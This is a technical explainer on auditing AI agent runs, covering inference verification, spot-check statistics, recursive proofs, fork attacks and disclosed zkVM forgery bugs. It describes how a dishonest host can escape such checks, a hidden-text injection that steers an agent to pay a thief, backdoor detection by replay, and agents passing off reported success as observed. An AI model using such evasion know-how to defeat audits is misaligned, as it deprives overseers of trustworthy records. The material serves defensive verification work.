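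A provider can still cheat in a layer that the auditor doesn't pick, or keep its changes within the rounding tolerance. Baser and colleagues rank the layers by their likely influence on the output, but a provider that knows a fixed ranking can tamper elsewhere. In their simulation, all such attacks escaped detection, but only 4% of them changed the output. When the auditor chose layers at random, only 20% of attacks escaped, but 11% both escaped and changed the output. The system also depends on a setup that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could later open a commitment to false values.

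If the auditor won't arrive for weeks, the provider has to store the activations until the auditor picks which ones to check, or be able to regenerate them bit for bit. Otherwise the values won't match the commitment.

### Checking the multiplications as they arrive

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger guarantee. A server does the large matrix multiplications, and the client's computer checks them and does everything else, including attention and normalisation. The system is unrelated to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, although it was tested on a Llama 4 model.

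The previous section checked a matrix product C = AB by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which saves work when B is a matrix. But when a model generates one token, it multiplies a weight matrix M by a single vector x to get y, and the check would take as long as the multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues therefore check only a few random entries of y. This is a poor check on its own, because if y has 5,000 entries and one is wrong, checking 100 entries finds the error 2% of the time.

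An error-correcting code solves the problem by spreading each error across many entries. Suppose the code guarantees that any error in y changes at least a tenth of the encoded entries. Checking 100 random encoded entries then misses the error with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. The errors also have a tiny chance of canceling out, but repeating the check makes both chances as small as the client wants. To compare the encoded entries with the correct ones, the client needs an encoded version of M, which depends only on the public weights. Someone can therefore compute it once and publish it for anyone to verify.

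This bound holds even against a server with unlimited computing power, and the server does almost no extra work. In tests over a gigabit connection, a laptop without a separate graphics card received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model that it couldn't have run itself, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU received and checked 24 to 33. The matrix products use whole numbers, so rounding differences don't affect them, and converting to whole numbers made the model only 0.2% worse at predicting text. Merbaum and colleagues say that the storage the client needs for the encoded weights is a key bottleneck.

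The check needs no secret key, so an auditor could in principle repeat it later on a saved copy of the server's messages. At the desktop's speeds, a gigabit connection could carry about 4 megabytes per token, so saving every reply might take a lot of disk space. The weights must be public, so this method doesn't help with a closed commercial model either.

### Replaying a closed model

The software replay in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* needs only ordinary access to the model, so it also works when the weights are secret. It is part of a larger design that treats three guarantees as separate:

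- *Capability integrity* means that the agent has only the tools and permissions that someone authorised. A certificate names the model and its version and contains a hash of the full list of tools, so adding a tool invalidates it.
- *Behavioural verifiability* means that the declared model really produced the replies. Replay, a TEE or a cryptographic proof can provide it.
- *Interaction auditability* means that signed, hash-linked records show who sent what to whom.

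Separating the guarantees is useful because each can hold without the others. If the contractor gave the invoice agent an unauthorised tool that changes suppliers' account numbers, a replay would still confirm every reply and the log would still be accurate.

For a replay, the verifier runs the declared model again with the recorded input, seed and settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. An agent can promise exact repetition, approximate repetition or neither, and if it promises neither, the result is always "inconclusive". Whoever sends the input signs a hash of it, so that a dishonest agent can't substitute an invented prompt that leads to the reply it wants. If one agent in a chain can't be checked, replays of the later agents show only that they correctly processed text derived from its unverified output.

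Approximate repetition relies on a measure called CharMatch, the share of positions at which both texts have the same character. In tests at temperature zero, repeated replies from the same model averaged 0.54 and replies from different models averaged 0.11. Same-model averages ranged from 0.17 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5. (The preprint describes 100 prompts with ten repeats for each of nine models, which would be 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400.) In at least 90% of trials in every configuration, the method detected models retrained to contain a hidden backdoor, because the retraining also changed their ordinary replies.

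It is much less useful against one altered reply. If the contractor changes 1,240 to 1,420 in "Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros, under A-7", 36 of the 38 characters still match, so CharMatch is 0.95. The suggested threshold for prose is only 0.10, because honest replies vary so much. In a reply of 100 characters or more, the change would pass even the strict threshold of 0.98, meant for code. The preprint combines CharMatch with three other measures, but they also compare whole texts. A payment agent would do better to compare the payee, the amount and the approval number exactly.

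| Method | Who needs the weights | What the verifier does | Provider's extra work | A cheat that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Verifier | Runs the model over the text | None, beyond sharing seeds | A few changed tokens in a large batch |
| TOPLOC | Verifier | Runs the model over the text and compares fingerprints | 141 ms per inference, about 8 bytes per token (Baser and colleagues) | A handwritten reply |
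| TensorCommitments | Verifier, for the parts it checks | Recomputes selected values | 99 ms per inference | Changes in unchecked layers |
| Maverick | Anyone, in encoded form | Checks the products and does the other steps | Almost none | A false prompt |
| Replay in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | Only the provider | Calls the model again and compares texts | One more call | A small edit to a reply |

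### Auditing a sample

An auditor can save work by checking only some of the replies. If a fraction f of the replies is false and the auditor checks k of them, picked at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one false reply is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

This assumes that each check is perfect. With f = 1% and k = 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of false replies | Chance of detection with 100 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
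|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 44 |
| 1% | 63% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4,603 |

The contractor has to hand over the complete transcript, or at least a commitment to it, before the auditor picks the sample. Otherwise the contractor could falsify only the replies that the auditor won't check.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses the same formula in reverse. If n random checks all pass, the auditor can be 99% confident that the share of replies that would fail is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 4.5% for 100 checks. That is reassuring if the concern is that a provider might be using a cheaper model, since it would have to do so often to save much money. But a run of 1,000 replies could still include 45 false ones.

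Real checks also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, 100 checks of an honest provider have a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against the provider. Token-DiFR avoids this problem by averaging over many tokens, which works well for a fault that affects all of them.

### One decisive false reply

Spot checks can easily miss a single false reply, even though one reply can do all the damage. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 model calls, and the contractor falsifies only the one that leads to a payment of 4,000 euros. An auditor who checks 100 replies at random has a 10% chance of including it, and needs to check 990 for a 99% chance. Maverick's error-correcting code turns one wrong entry into many, which makes the error easier to find by sampling, but there is no comparable way to spread one false reply across a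 transcript.

A large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. With a 10% chance of being caught, the contractor would have to expect a fine of more than 36,000 euros, on top of returning the money, for the fraud to lose money on average. No fine will deter a contractor that plans to disappear afterwards.

A better plan is to check every reply that leads directly to a payment. This would catch a forged "Pay", but it can miss tampering with a much earlier reply that affects the payment. For example, the model's summary of a supplier's email at step 40 might mention that the account number has changed. If the contractor deletes that sentence, the model may recommend payment at step 700, and a check of step 700 will pass because the model did produce that reply from that prompt.

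Checking all 1,000 replies may be affordable. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so reading 1,000 prompts of 10,000 tokens each should cost at most tens of dollars. It is harder to tell a forged token from an honest rounding difference. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, when provider and auditor used the same set-up, only about one honest token in 10,000 had a test score above 0.9. If "Hold" beat "Pay" by 2 points, a forged "Pay" would stand out. But in one set-up where the provider used an older type of GPU, one honest token in 1,000 scored above 4. A run with 100,000 tokens of replies would contain about a hundred such tokens, all scoring higher than the forged one.

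For an agent that moves money, it therefore seems worth keeping the hardware and software identical across runs, or using a whole-number model such as Sable's, so that honest runs match exactly. The auditor can then treat any difference in a reply as a reason to investigate.

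## Proving a whole execution history

Suppose the auditor has a certificate for each of the invoice agent's three steps and good evidence for all six outside replies. To accept the run as a whole, the auditor needs five conditions to hold:

1. The run started from an agreed state, with invoices 17 and 18 unpaid and no approvals.
2. Every step followed F and the payment rule.
3. Every step started from the state in which the previous step ended.
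4. Every model reply and tool result came from the service named in the transcript.
5. The record leaves nothing out, whether a step, a discarded run or a payment made elsewhere.

Step certificates cover the second condition, and web proofs or attested hardware can cover the fourth. In a short run, the first and third need no new cryptography, because each certificate contains commitments to the states before and after its step. The auditor can check the first condition by comparing the first commitment with the company's own, and the third by checking that each later certificate begins where the previous one ended.

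A million steps would need a million certificates. At the verification speeds reported for small rules, checking them would take between 17 minutes and three and a half days. A *recursive proof* replaces them with one short proof that the first three conditions hold. It also covers the fourth if the prover includes the evidence for each reply, but the fifth has to be shown another way.

### Handing on a proof with the state

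In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), Valiant imagined a computation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation works on it until death, then hands the current state to the next, with a proof that the state is correct. Later generations have no time to recheck the earlier work, so the proof has to stay short however long the computation has run.

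Passing on every past state would prove the whole history, but the record would grow with each step. Short proofs of long computations already existed in 2008, but making one required enough memory to hold the entire computation. Valiant solved this by merging proofs. A prover that has one proof that s(0) leads to s(1) and another that s(1) leads to s(2) can merge them by proving that it has seen both. The merged proof is as short as either original, and the prover can discard the originals.

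The merged proof has to be an argument of knowledge, which shows that the prover has the earlier proofs. Showing only that valid proofs exist would establish nothing, because false statements also have proofs that a verifier would accept, even though nobody can find them.

Valiant's machine takes no input once it has started, but an agent receives new replies at every step. Later systems let the prover supply new input in each step's witness. In *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, Afshar and Goyal formally treat the case where inputs become available only while the program runs.

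### Folding

The direct way to build a recursive proof is to write the SNARK's verifier as equations and add them to the equations for F. Each new proof then shows that F ran correctly and that the verifier accepted the previous proof. However, the verifier's equations can far outnumber those for a small F.

Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, in *Nova*, avoid verifying a proof at each step. Their prover merges the equations of the latest step into a running set, a technique called *folding*, and proves only the merged set at the end. Nova-style folding takes a random linear combination of the two sets, as *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) explains. A single equation, a × b = c, is enough to show how. Suppose one step claims that 2 × 3 = 6 and the next claims that 4 × 5 = 20. With a random r = 10, the prover adds ten times the second step's numbers to the first's:

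- a = 2 + 10 × 4 = 42
- b = 3 + 10 × 5 = 53
- c = 6 + 10 × 20 = 206

But 42 × 53 is 2,226, so the merged numbers don't satisfy the original equation. Nova therefore uses a relaxed equation with two extra numbers, u and e:

a × b = u × c + e

An ordinary step has u = 1 and e = 0. Folding gives u = 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 and e = 10 × T, where T corrects for the cross terms:

T = 2×5 + 4×3 − 20 − 6 = −4

The right side is now 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226, and the equation balances.

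Suppose the second step falsely claims that 4 × 5 = 21. Then c is 216, and the equation balances only if T = −15. The prover has to commit to T before it learns r, and a different r would require a different T (−16 if r were 11). When r is drawn from an enormous range, the prover has almost no chance of guessing the right T.

A real step has thousands of equations, and the prover folds all of them with the same r. It also proves that it folded correctly, which adds about 20,000 equations per step, whatever the size of F. Kothapalli and colleagues report that the direct method adds over ten times as many, or over a hundred times as many if the SNARK has no trusted setup. Even 20,000 is a lot for a simple payment rule, nearly 40 times the 531 equations in the authorisation prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, but it adds only 2% to an F with a million equations.

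Each step of that larger size took about one second on a 16-core server. The running proof is tens of megabytes, so the prover compresses it at the end with a zkSNARK. Compression took about 25 seconds and produced a proof of 8 to 9 kilobytes.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of SNARK vulnerabilities, describes a weakness in Nova that arises when steps take outside data. An attacker who can extract the witness for every step but the last can change the data in the last step and derive a new valid proof. For the invoice agent, that data would include the bank's answer. If the equations also check that the answer is authentic, the attacker needs a second genuine answer from the bank.

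### The statement for the three invoices

Let h(t) be the commitment to state s(t), let K identify the approved program, and let Π(t) be the proof that covers the first t steps. The public data for Π(t+1) are K, h(0), h(t+1) and the number of steps, t + 1. The prover shows that it knows s(t), m(t), o(t), evidence for both replies, and the earlier proof, such that:

- Π(t) is valid for K, h(0), h(t) and t. (At t = 0, there is no earlier proof.)
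- h(t) is the commitment to s(t).
- The evidence shows that m(t) and o(t) came from the services that the specification names.
- s(t+1) = F(s(t), m(t), o(t)), and the step obeys the payment rule.
- h(t+1) is the commitment to s(t+1).

The auditor receives only Π(3) and its public data. If K is on the approved list and h(0) matches the company's commitment to the starting state, three valid steps connect that state to the one in h(3). Every layer has to use the same K. Otherwise the contractor could prove steps 0 and 1 with a program that has no payment limit and use the approved program only for step 2.

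Nova's measurements for a million-equation F give an idea of how the costs grow:

| | 3 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript entries the host stores | 3 | 1 million |
| Time to fold the steps | About 3 s | About 12 days |
| Time to compress the final proof | About 25 s | About 25 s |
| Size of the compressed proof | 8–9 KB | 8–9 KB |

The auditor's work also stays the same. However, Nova requires every step to use the same equations, so F must be large enough for the agent's longest state. An agent that keeps its whole conversation in the state would waste most of that capacity in its early steps. Keeping the state in a Merkle tree and giving each step only the entries it needs would reduce this waste.

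### Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID*, published in December 2025, applies recursion to an agent's conversation with the zkVM RISC Zero. Two proofs precede the first turn. One compares a face scan of the operator with a stored template, and the other compares the agent's configuration with a hash stored on Ethereum. At each turn, the program inside the zkVM then performs three tasks:

1. It verifies the proof from the previous turn.
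2. It checks the record of the encrypted connection to the model or tool, including the server's certificate, the derivation of the session keys and the authentication tag on the reply.
3. It runs the loop's own code on the decrypted reply and commits to the new state.

The measurements come from a laptop with an Apple M1 chip:

| Proof | Time to prove | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
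| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The three turns took 116 seconds in total, which may be the source of the 120 seconds that *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives for proving full model inference. The proofs for these turns do not cover model inference, however, because the model runs at a remote service and the zkVM only processes its reply.

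The proof grows by about 250 kilobytes per turn, although the paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes. The prototype uses RISC Zero's "composite" format, which seems to include the earlier proofs in full instead of compressing them. At this rate, a run of 1,000 turns would have a proof of about 250 megabytes that takes 25 seconds to verify. Generating that proof on the laptop would take almost 11 hours.

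A more serious problem is that the contractor can forge the replies. It runs the agent's software, which supplies the session keys as private data, and the protocol has no notary or proxy. As on any ordinary TLS connection, someone with those keys can forge "paid, reference P-902" with a valid tag, and every check in the second task would pass. Only someone without the keys would have to break TLS to forge a reply, so the paper's claim that forgery requires breaking TLS doesn't hold for the contractor. As described, the protocol therefore doesn't meet the fourth condition against a dishonest host. Replacing the check on replies with a web proof that involves an outside witness would fix this.

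The face scan has a similar gap. Both the new scan and the stored template are private inputs, so a contractor who has the template can submit it as both and get a perfect match.

### zkAgent and the single pass

A recursive proof of the loop can accept model replies that a notary has attested. Proving the model's computation as well takes much more work, because each request includes the whole history. Wang and colleagues designed zkAgent for cases where the provider may be dishonest, and it avoids most of this repeated work.

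The method relies on *causal attention*. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to other tokens. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The values the model computes for token 50 are therefore the same whether the text stops there or continues to token 512.

When the invoice agent has finished, the prover can run its whole conversation through the model in one forward pass, which gives the model's scores at every position. The conversation includes the company's instructions, "Pay invoice 17, 320 euros", the bank's answer, and "Request approval for invoice 18". For each token the model wrote, the proof shows that the decoding rule picks that token from those scores. A system that proves each new token separately has to process the earlier text again every time.

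The model didn't write the bank's answer, so the proof has to establish its origin in another way. zkAgent uses a web proof if the tool is a remote service, and a zkVM proof of execution if the tool is a program that the provider runs. The main proof binds these subproofs to the tool results in the transcript, so the provider can't prove one answer and show the model another. Checking the 500-euro limit would need its own equations.

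zkAgent also proves the less glamorous parts of inference, from looking up the numbers that represent each token to choosing the next one. Its conversion to whole numbers depends only on the weights, so it doesn't change with the input, and an honest prover never meets a text that it can't prove.

zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, or about 205 seconds in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that proving was 767 times as fast as with zkGPT. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured that system at 185 times the speed of ZKML. If Wang and colleagues' comparison counts 512 separate zkGPT proofs, a factor of 512 in the speedup comes from making one proof for the whole transcript, and zkAgent is only about 1.5 times as fast per proof.

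*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar speed with a different system, about 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2, or 0.34 seconds per token. It reports 86 tokens per minute on Gemma 3, a newer model.

Wang and colleagues also proved a run of a real coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds. They conclude that verifiable agent execution is practical. Their abstract gives neither the model nor the number of tokens for that run. At GPT-2's rate, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, which is less than a page of text, but the length could be quite different with a larger model or better hardware. Without knowing the model and the number of tokens, we can't use the result to predict how long it would take to prove what a current coding agent does. The paper is a preprint, which Wang and colleagues had submitted to the USENIX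 Security conference.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects that zkAgent needs minutes per query, which is too slow for a personal assistant that has to respond within a second. This delay is a good reason not to make the user wait for the proof, but it matters much less to an auditor who arrives weeks later. The paper also objects that a model can run exactly as committed and still give a confident wrong answer, which is a problem for the auditor too.

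### The cost of a long run

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 model calls, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The final transcript has 200,000 tokens. With a separate proof for each call, the prover would have to process

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve's speed on one GPU, this would take more than 25 hours. A single pass over 200,000 tokens would take about 30 minutes.

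That estimate assumes that the work of proving grows in proportion to the text's length, which is true of most of the model but not of attention. FlashProve's speed is for texts of 1,024 tokens. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, and a text of 200,000 tokens has about 20 billion such pairs, almost 200 times as many as the same text cut into 1,024-token pieces.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable reports 77 tokens per second for four texts of 4,000 tokens and 53 for one text of 16,000. If the time per token rises linearly with length, it would reach about 0.11 seconds at 200,000 tokens, and the whole run would take about six hours. This extrapolates a company's own alpha results to more than twelve times the longest text it tested. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is still a better planning figure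 than 30 minutes.

Six hours on one GPU would be acceptable for an audit of large payments. Memory could be the harder limit, because the prover has to store or recompute the intermediate values for the whole text. Splitting the pass into pieces and linking them recursively might help, but *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) argues that folding and recursion are generally unsuitable for problems with a lot of input data. Proving a model with billions of weights is such a problem. It is more promising to prove the model in large batches and use recursion only for the small program around it.

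### Where the single pass breaks down

All these savings require the transcript to be one continuous text that one model read from beginning to end. Transcripts from long-running agents often don't meet this requirement.

Many agents shorten their history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), which studies this kind of compression, cites half a dozen systems that prune or manage an agent's context. Suppose the software replaces the first 100,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary. The later replies depend on the summary, so a pass over the original text would give different scores, and honest replies could fail the check. The prover needs one pass that ends with the summary and another that starts with it, as well as a proof that F made the replacement. One summary per run is manageable and reduces the attention computation. But if the software prunes old text before every call,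 the prover needs a separate pass for each call.

Switching models during a run has a similar effect. If a cheap model handles the first half and an expensive one takes over, the second model has to process the first half again because it can't use the first model's intermediate values. Each model needs its own pass and its own commitment to its weights. The original Nova can't link these passes because all its steps share the same equations. SuperNova allows the steps in a chain to run different programs, and *HyperNova* (Kothapalli and Setty, 2023) later incorporated it into a newer scheme.

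Sub-agents make the execution history a tree rather than a chain. A coding agent may send one sub-agent to search the documentation and another to run tests, each with its own prompt. The parent can treat each sub-agent's answer as a tool result with a proof attached. *PCC* (2026) traces the general theory to Chiesa and Tromer's *proof-carrying data*, in which every message between machines carries a proof of the computation that produced it. o1Labs describes a product design in which each sub-agent's proof folds into its parent's until a single receipt covers the whole workflow, but its post contains no measurements.

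Rules that depend on totals are harder to check when tools run in parallel. Suppose the company also limits spending to 500 euros a day, and the agent makes two payments of 300 euros at the same moment. Each payment is valid when checked against the starting state, in which the agent has spent nothing, but together they exceed the limit. Either F has to put the payments in a fixed order and check the second against the state the first produced, or a proof that merges the two branches has to check the combined total. Parallel tools are less of a problem for the model itself, because it reads the results in whatever order the software put them in the prompt.

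### A second, hidden chain

Even a perfect recursive proof shows only that a valid path exists from the starting state to the final one. Other valid paths may exist too.

Suppose the company adds a rule that each approval can be used only once. After step 1, the contractor saves a copy of s(2), in which A-7 is on file and invoice 18 is unpaid. The agent pays invoice 18 and the bank replies with P-902. The contractor then starts a second agent from the saved copy. This agent also finds the approval unused, pays the same 1,240 euros again and gets P-903. Both chains have valid proofs, and all the replies in them are genuine. If the supplier is colluding with the contractor, they can share the extra money and show the auditor only the first chain.

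Splitting a history this way is called a *fork*. In a *rollback*, the host replaces the current state with an old one. Attested hardware alone doesn't prevent either if the loop saves its state on the contractor's disk, because last week's file also has a valid signature.

A counter that only goes up can expose a rollback. The company's server keeps the counter, and a step is valid only if it first obtains the next value. If step 2 took value 3, an agent restarted from s(2) would receive value 4 instead of 3 and find that its saved state is out of date. The contractor must not be able to reset the counter or create a second one for the same run.

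With a public log, the contractor has to publish each new commitment under the run's number. Anyone who read the log could then see two different successors to h(2). Prices can stay secret, because the log needs only hashes. Gopalakrishna's audit log, for example, contains commitments, proof hashes, rule versions and the names of the agents, but none of the values. The log's operator could still show the auditor one version and the company another, so readers have to compare Merkle roots. The log also doesn't reveal a fork that the contractor never publishes.

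External timestamps limit when a run can have taken place. If the company puts a fresh random number into s(0) at 11:50 and a timestamp service signs h(3) at noon, the run took place within those ten minutes. This prevents the contractor from spending a week trying different versions, but the contractor can still run twenty copies in parallel and have only one of them stamped.

| Outside record | What it can expose | What can stay hidden |
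|---|---|---|
| Counter | A restart from an old state | A copy that never asks for a number |
| Public log | Two published successors to one state | An unpublished fork |
| Timestamp | A run backdated or prepared in advance | Parallel runs in the same period |

In all three cases, the hidden chain is never entered in the outside record, so actions have to be impossible without an entry there. For payments, this can build on the exclusive bank credentials discussed earlier. The company's payment server stores the latest accepted commitment, h(2). It pays only if a request includes a valid proof that starts from h(2), and it then replaces h(2) with the next commitment. The second agent's request still starts from h(2), so the server refuses it. The server has to accept or refuse a request before the bank replies, so the proof must cover the payment request, and the bank's reply is added to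 the state afterwards.

*PCM* (2026) uses an outside recorder for messages between agents. In its example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The agents' tool calls go through a signing service that they can't control, and no agent has a signing key. The service must also label each tool call in the signed record as either observed by the service or only reported by an agent. If agents set this label themselves, they could present their own claims of success as observed facts.

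For the invoice company, a payment server like this would prevent the double payment without any proof of the model. It wouldn't detect discarded model runs, because they never reach the server. To detect those, the auditor still needs a count of model calls from the provider or from a notary whose signature the payment server requires.

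## Errors in the specification, the proof system and the verifier

The money can still go to the wrong place even if the company has a recursive proof of the run, authenticated replies and a payment server that refuses forks, and the auditor's software accepts all of it. The company may have written a bad rule, the equations may leave out part of the rule, or the program that checks the proof may have a bug.

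### Rules that miss their purpose

The agent can also avoid needing approval for invoice 19 by paying the 620 euros in two parts of 310. The rule limits single payments, but the company wanted to limit the total spent on an invoice without approval.

The obvious repair is to apply the limit to the total of all payments with the same invoice number. A supplier colluding with the contractor could still evade the limit by sending two invoices for 310 euros each. A weekly limit per supplier would stop that, but it would also delay payment to an honest supplier who delivers twice in a week, and a supplier with two company names could get around it. The finance manager would probably recognise all of these tricks on sight, but nobody has a formula for detecting them all.

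Hidden text in an agent's input can also cause a wrong payment. In the example of invoice 21, a line in white type gives a thief's account number, and the model requests a payment of 480 euros to it. A web proof would show that the reply is genuine, and provable inference would show that the committed model computed it from the prompt, including the hidden line. The loop followed F exactly, and 480 euros is below the limit. This payment would fail if the company added a clause requiring the account to match its own supplier register. But hidden text could also lead the model to pay a registered supplier for goods that never arrived. To catch that, the rule would have to require a delivery note from someone other than the supplier.

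Gabbay writes that this specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone" and leaves it to governance and risk management. His list of future work includes templates for common agent actions, records of which policy version applied, and independent review of the policies. The templates look especially useful because every company with a payment limit has the problem of split payments, and one company's fix would work for the others.

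Mathematics can't determine what a company wants, but it can compare two descriptions of it. The company could separately write down the goal that no invoice above 500 euros gets paid in full without an approval, then have software search for payments that the rule permits but that violate the goal. The search would almost immediately find that a 620-euro invoice can be paid in two payments of 310 euros. It would miss the two invoices involved in collusion, because they violate neither the rule nor the goal.

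Ordinary tests can also help find errors in the rule. If someone writes the limit as 50,001, meaning cents, but the agent pays in euros, the rule permits unapproved payments of 50,000 euros. A test that expects the rule to refuse an unapproved payment of 1,240 euros would catch this. An auditor can also delete the clauses of the rule one at a time and rerun the tests after each deletion. If all the tests still pass, none of them checks the deleted clause.

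### Equations that leave something out

A good rule only helps if the equations enforce it. In the cap proof described earlier, a payment of 620 euros fails because the 500-euro cap minus the payment is −120, which isn't a sum of bits with positive weights. If the programmer forgets the equation that forces the bit with weight 8 to be 0 or 1, the contractor can put −15 in that place, and the payment passes because −15 × 8 = −120. Proofs for payments within the cap still verify, so tests with only those payments would never reveal the mistake.

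CIRCL's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) describes a bug of this kind in RISC Zero versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. Many processor instructions read two registers and write the result to a third. Because a constraint was missing, a dishonest prover could make the virtual machine treat the first value as equal to the second. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0, which is the right answer for 5 divided by 5. If F used such an instruction to test whether 500 is less than 1,240, a dishonest prover could make the machine compare 1,240 with itself, and F would not require an approval. Christoph Hochrainer reported the bug through a bug bounty in June 2025. RISC Zero rated it critical and added the constraint.

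In October 2025 RISC Zero disclosed a different flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61588* (2025), a malicious host could answer a program's request for input with data that overwrote any part of the program's memory. The contractor could have supplied a "bank reply" that also changed the payment limit. All programs built with the affected versions were vulnerable, so their owners had to rebuild them. A rebuilt program normally has a new identifier, so the auditor has to replace the old one on the approved list.

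### A proof that 42 is prime

Researchers at LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned forged proofs in SP1 without changing the program they claimed to have run. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes the steps:

1. They stopped the program as soon as it reached its main function, before it had computed anything.
2. They inserted an output of their choice. SP1 normally fixes the output at the very end of a run, and this run never got there.
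3. They had SP1's ordinary prover make a proof of this fragment, which came in two parts.
4. They threw away the second part and marked the first as a complete run.

The first layer of SP1's recursion failed to check that the program had finished, so an honest verifier accepted a proof that 42 is prime and another that the prover knew the secret key behind the first Bitcoin address. The contractor could have used the same flaw to prove any final state for the invoices without running F.

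The later layers did contain the check, so the forged proof could not have passed them. An auditor could have accepted it only by letting the host skip the last stages to save computation, instead of requiring the fully wrapped proof.

Guibas writes in *SP1 Security Update* that Succinct, the company behind SP1, had found the missing check independently and added it in the next version, SP1 Turbo. LambdaClass and Succinct disagreed about the second step. LambdaClass considered the unprotected output a separate bug, since a program that halts early leaves its output open to forgery. Succinct replied that developers have no reason to halt a program that way and are responsible for writing safe programs. Either way, someone who reviews F for the invoice company now has to look for an early halt as well as for the 500-euro check.

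Guibas also reports a bug in the way SP1 matched the prover's claims to the tables they described. Two outside audits had covered that code, and Succinct's own team found the bug later.

### Choosing the answer after seeing the question

Another SP1 flaw came from Plonky3, a library SP1 depends on. To save work, the verifier checks many claimed values at once by adding them up with random weights, which the Fiat–Shamir transform derives from a hash. Plonky3 left the claimed values out of that hash, so a prover could learn the weights before choosing the values.

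Suppose the committed data contain an internal helper value of 7 and an approved amount of 1,040 euros. With weights of 1 and 10, the total is 7 + 10 × 1,040 = 10,407. A contractor who already knows the weights can claim an approval of 1,240 euros and set the helper value to −1,993. The total is again 10,407, so the check passes. Lev Soukhanov and Onur Kilic reported the flaw, and the fix was to hash the claimed values before drawing the weights.

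OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found the same mistake in six proof systems, including Jolt, one of the zkVMs that Gabbay names. In all six, the hash left out some value that affected the verifier's equations. In most of them, a forger only had to solve a few linear equations. OtterSec challenged readers to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s.

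Each fix took one or two lines of code. OtterSec blames the repeated mistake partly on academic papers, which usually describe a live exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Different teams also build different layers of these systems, and each team may assume that another layer does the hashing. Jolt's developers fixed their bug in October 2025. In May 2026, *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* (Kim, 2026) reported a new bug that made the verifier accept a forged proof of an execution that had never happened.

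Recursion adds places for such errors. In SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, a dishonest prover could build a recursive proof on top of a proof that the ordinary verifier would reject, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-40323*. The recursive verifier used two descriptions of the size of the execution tables and never checked that they agreed. The bug was found through SP1's bounty programme, and the fix compares the two descriptions, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026).

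| System | Disclosed | What a prover could forge | Found by | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 before Turbo | Early 2025 | Any output of an approved program | LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned; also Succinct | Check that the run finished |
| SP1, through Plonky3 | Early 2025 | False claims about committed data | Soukhanov and Kilic | Hash the claims first |
| RISC Zero 2.0.0–2.0.2 | June 2025 | Wrong results of single instructions | Hochrainer | Add the missing constraint |
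| RISC Zero, input function | October 2025 | A run with altered memory | – | New versions of the software |
| Six proof systems | March 2026 | False public claims | OtterSec | Hash the missing values |
| SP1 6.0.0–6.0.2 | April 2026 | A recursive proof built on an invalid one | Bug bounty | Compare the two table sizes |
| Jolt | May 2026 | A run that never happened | Kim | Add the missing equality check |

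Disclosures like these weaken evidence that the auditor has already accepted. A receipt from RISC Zero 2.0.1 looked conclusive until June 2025 but proves little now. If the contractor kept the transcript, it can make a new proof with the repaired version. A host that uses recursion should therefore keep the step data, even though the proof no longer needs them. LambdaClass suggests a quicker test for the SP1 forgery. The value that shows where the program stopped is public, so it can be checked in stored proofs to see whether anyone exploited the bug.

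The auditor could also require proofs from two different zkVMs, so that a forger would need a bug in each. Different zkVMs can have similar bugs, which limits the added protection. OtterSec found the same kind of mistake in six systems.

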